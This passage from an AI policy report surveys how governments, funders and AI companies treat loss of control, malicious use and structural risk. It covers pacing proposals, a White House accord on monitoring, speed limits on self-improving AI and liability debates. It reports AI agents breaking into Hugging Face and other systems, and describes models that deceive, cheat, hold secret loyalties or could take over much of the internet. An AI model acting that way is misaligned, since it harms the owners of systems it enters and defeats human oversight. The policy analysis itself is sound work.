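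Governments take a wider view, but their rules for the most capable models look much the same. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, names four "systemic" risks: weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. (In EU law, "systemic" refers to large-scale risks from the most capable models, not to every broad effect on society.) Companies that sign the code must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to society as a whole. These could include structural risks, but the code leaves each company to decide whether to look for them.

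In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced AI. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes them as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve an AI model helping with certain weapons, committing serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Because the definition requires a single incident, billions of people could lose their influence through gradual disempowerment without anything happening that had to be reported.

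| Institution or rule | Loss of control | Malicious use | Structural risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, 2025 | AI that automates AI research | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | No category |
| OpenAI's framework, 2025 | AI that improves itself | Biological and chemical dangers, cyberattacks | No category |
| Google DeepMind's framework, 2025 | Automated AI research, misaligned models | The same weapons as Anthropic, cyberattacks, manipulation | No category |
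| EU code of practice, 2025 | Named | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation | Only if a company identifies it |
| UK AI Security Institute | Tests of models and grants for alignment research | Weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, child abuse | Some grants |
| California's law | Models that evade control | Weapons and serious crimes | Left out by the definition of catastrophe |

Governments do work on these problems, despite the empty column. Labour ministries study automation, competition authorities investigate large technology companies, and arms control officials worry about nuclear stability. But they mostly don't ask whether the harm could become permanent and worldwide, which is what would make a structural risk existential.

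### Where grants go

Funders' calls for proposals show a similar preference. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) planned to spend about $40 million on technical safety research over five months. That July the AI Security Institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. It had earlier offered £8.5 million for research on "systemic" safety, meaning how to protect the society that uses AI.

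The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology and makes grants, is one of the few funders to single out the concentration of power. In 2024 it offered up to $4 million for projects on this. Its Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 warns against replacing people in more and more roles and "concentrating power in unaccountable institutions", which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

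Open Philanthropy's single call for technical research was about ten times the size of the Future of Life Institute's for work on concentrated power. The comparison is rough, because each figure describes one call and not everything the funder spends. It also depends on which spending is counted. An economist who studies how automation affects wages is working on a structural risk, but the grant will probably be listed under labour economics. Police and intelligence budgets also contain large sums for preventing malicious use that no list of AI safety grants would include. The figures support only the narrow conclusion that funders who set out to reduce catastrophic risk from AI have put far more into technical research than into the study of power.

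### The turn to pacing

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The incident rattled even the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. He said it had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later said AI development might have to slow down so that society had time "to harden around some of these new capability levels".

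A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which warns that companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) reproduces the text and gives a count of 1,224 signatures. According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), the signatories wanted the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

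*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further in September and called for companies to slow down now. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody would have known what to do with the extra time. The models of that period were too simple to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. Current models can deceive, cheat and break into computers, so researchers could learn a great deal from an extra year or two. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over much of the internet.

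The September plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee, much as banks sometimes host government supervisors. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step. The second is harder because competition law can forbid rivals to agree to hold back a product, and Amodei says some forms of coordination would need the government's support.

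Companies and legislators each asked the other to act. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) on 4 September, the lawmakers behind three state AI laws called on companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework immediately. They thought such coordination was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe. By the end of November, the heads of several of those companies were asking governments for binding limits.

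#### A voluntary accord

The White House chose voluntary commitments. On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use.
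2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent auditor checks it again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

The accord mentions cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems their developers never meant them to enter. It therefore covers malicious use and part of the control problem, but it doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI. Trump called it morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." An accord like this may help companies that already want to be careful, but a company that thinks its rivals will ignore their promises still has the same reason to cut its tests.

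#### How a speed limit would work

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and outside evaluators inside companies. The legislation would also put a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself and let the government control the pace of the most advanced AI. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that the government could block training or a release. According to a newsletter by Parekh (2026), Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of this wait to itself.

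A hypothetical example shows why the wait might matter. Suppose a company takes nine months to develop each new model. A three-month wait lengthens the cycle to twelve months, so the company produces one model a year instead of 1.3. Now suppose AI has taken over the research and the company needs only one month. It could then produce twelve models a year without the wait, each designed by the last, but only three with it. The rule hardly affects ordinary progress but greatly slows the feedback loop that Amodei wants to prevent. It doesn't limit how much each model improves on the last, however, so a company might respond by making larger improvements each time.

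On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards worked before crossing each threshold. They argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed a call by Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

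| Measure | Loss of control | Malicious use | Structural risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Would help to slow automated AI research | Could give defenders more time | Could offer companies a way out of a race |
| White House Accord | Monitoring of alignment and unintended hacking | Cyber, biological and chemical threats | Leaves the race as it is |
| Amodei's five principles | Evaluators and a speed limit | Risk assessments and testing | Would set a pace for every leading US developer |
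| Altman and Brockman's limits | Caps how far AI may surpass people | Little direct effect | Would restrain competitors equally |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration | Calls for trustworthy AI | Not its focus | Replacement of people, concentrated power |

Pacing is the main measure here that acts on a structural cause. A company that wants to test its model for three months can do so without falling behind if the law makes its rivals wait as well. But pacing does much less to address structural harm. Amodei's September essay lists serious economic disruption among the main risks of AI, yet none of the five principles concerns jobs, wages or who owns the technology. A slower transition would give governments more time to deal with these issues, if they chose to.

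The power to block training could also make one structural risk worse, because a president could use that power against every other developer to keep the best AI for loyal officials. Outside evaluators would offer some protection, since they might notice a model with secret loyalties, but only if they could report to someone other than the president. The proposals also leave out much of the world. Amodei opposes a general pause partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, and wants the United States to keep its export controls while it seeks an agreement with China.

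### Whom the rules would favour

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. He argues that a large company with one family of models can easily afford the fixed costs of audits and evaluators, but that the many businesses that adapt small models for their own use could not.

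The arithmetic supports Sacks if the rules apply to every developer. Compliance costs of $50 million a year would take 0.1% of a company's revenue if it brings in $50 billion, and all of it if it brings in $50 million. Legislators can avoid this by exempting small developers. California reserves its heaviest duties for developers that build the most advanced models and have revenue above $500 million. But VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially ones that people can download and strip of their safeguards. An exemption that answers the objection about regulatory capture may therefore leave smaller models less protected against malicious use.

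A uniform speed limit could also help the leading companies by making it harder for anyone to overtake them. According to VandeHei and Allen, Amodei confirmed that Anthropic had postponed releases and delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks. This makes it less likely that the proposal is only a way to hold back competitors, but a six-week delay does less harm to a company in the lead than to one that is behind.

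Sacks's objection is close to one Bryson made in 2023. Bryson thought that warnings of extinction were a way to weaken Europe's planned rules on AI, while Sacks thinks they are a way to obtain rules that small companies can't afford to follow. Companies could in principle do both, by resisting laws about the harm they cause now and supporting laws that burden their rivals. That is a good reason to let people outside the industry write the rules, but it gives little reason to think that AI systems are easy to control.

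CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* reports Sacks's view that safety is the developers' responsibility and that fear of AI is "becoming a panic". Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks would rely on product liability, which lets people sue for the harm a product does, rather than requiring companies to get approval in advance. The European Union's strict liability rules start on 9 December 2026.

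Liability suits some of these risks better than others. It would work well for an incident like the break-ins by Claude models, where the victims know who harmed them and the damage is small enough to pay for. It works less well for a pandemic. If a company worth $500 billion helped to cause $5 trillion of damage, its victims could recover at most a tenth of their losses, so the company would have too little reason to prevent that damage. After a permanent loss of control, there might be no court to sue in. If a translator's profession disappears because thousands of businesses have each bought AI, the translator has no obvious defendant to sue.

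Congress would have to pass any of these laws, and it has passed little on AI so far. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects AI laws to become easier to pass in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses, although the White House may still be unreceptive. Voters told pollsters and candidates during the midterm elections that they were unhappy about AI. Their worries include unemployment and cyberattacks as well as extinction, so a bill that dealt only with runaway superintelligence would leave out much of what they want Congress to address.
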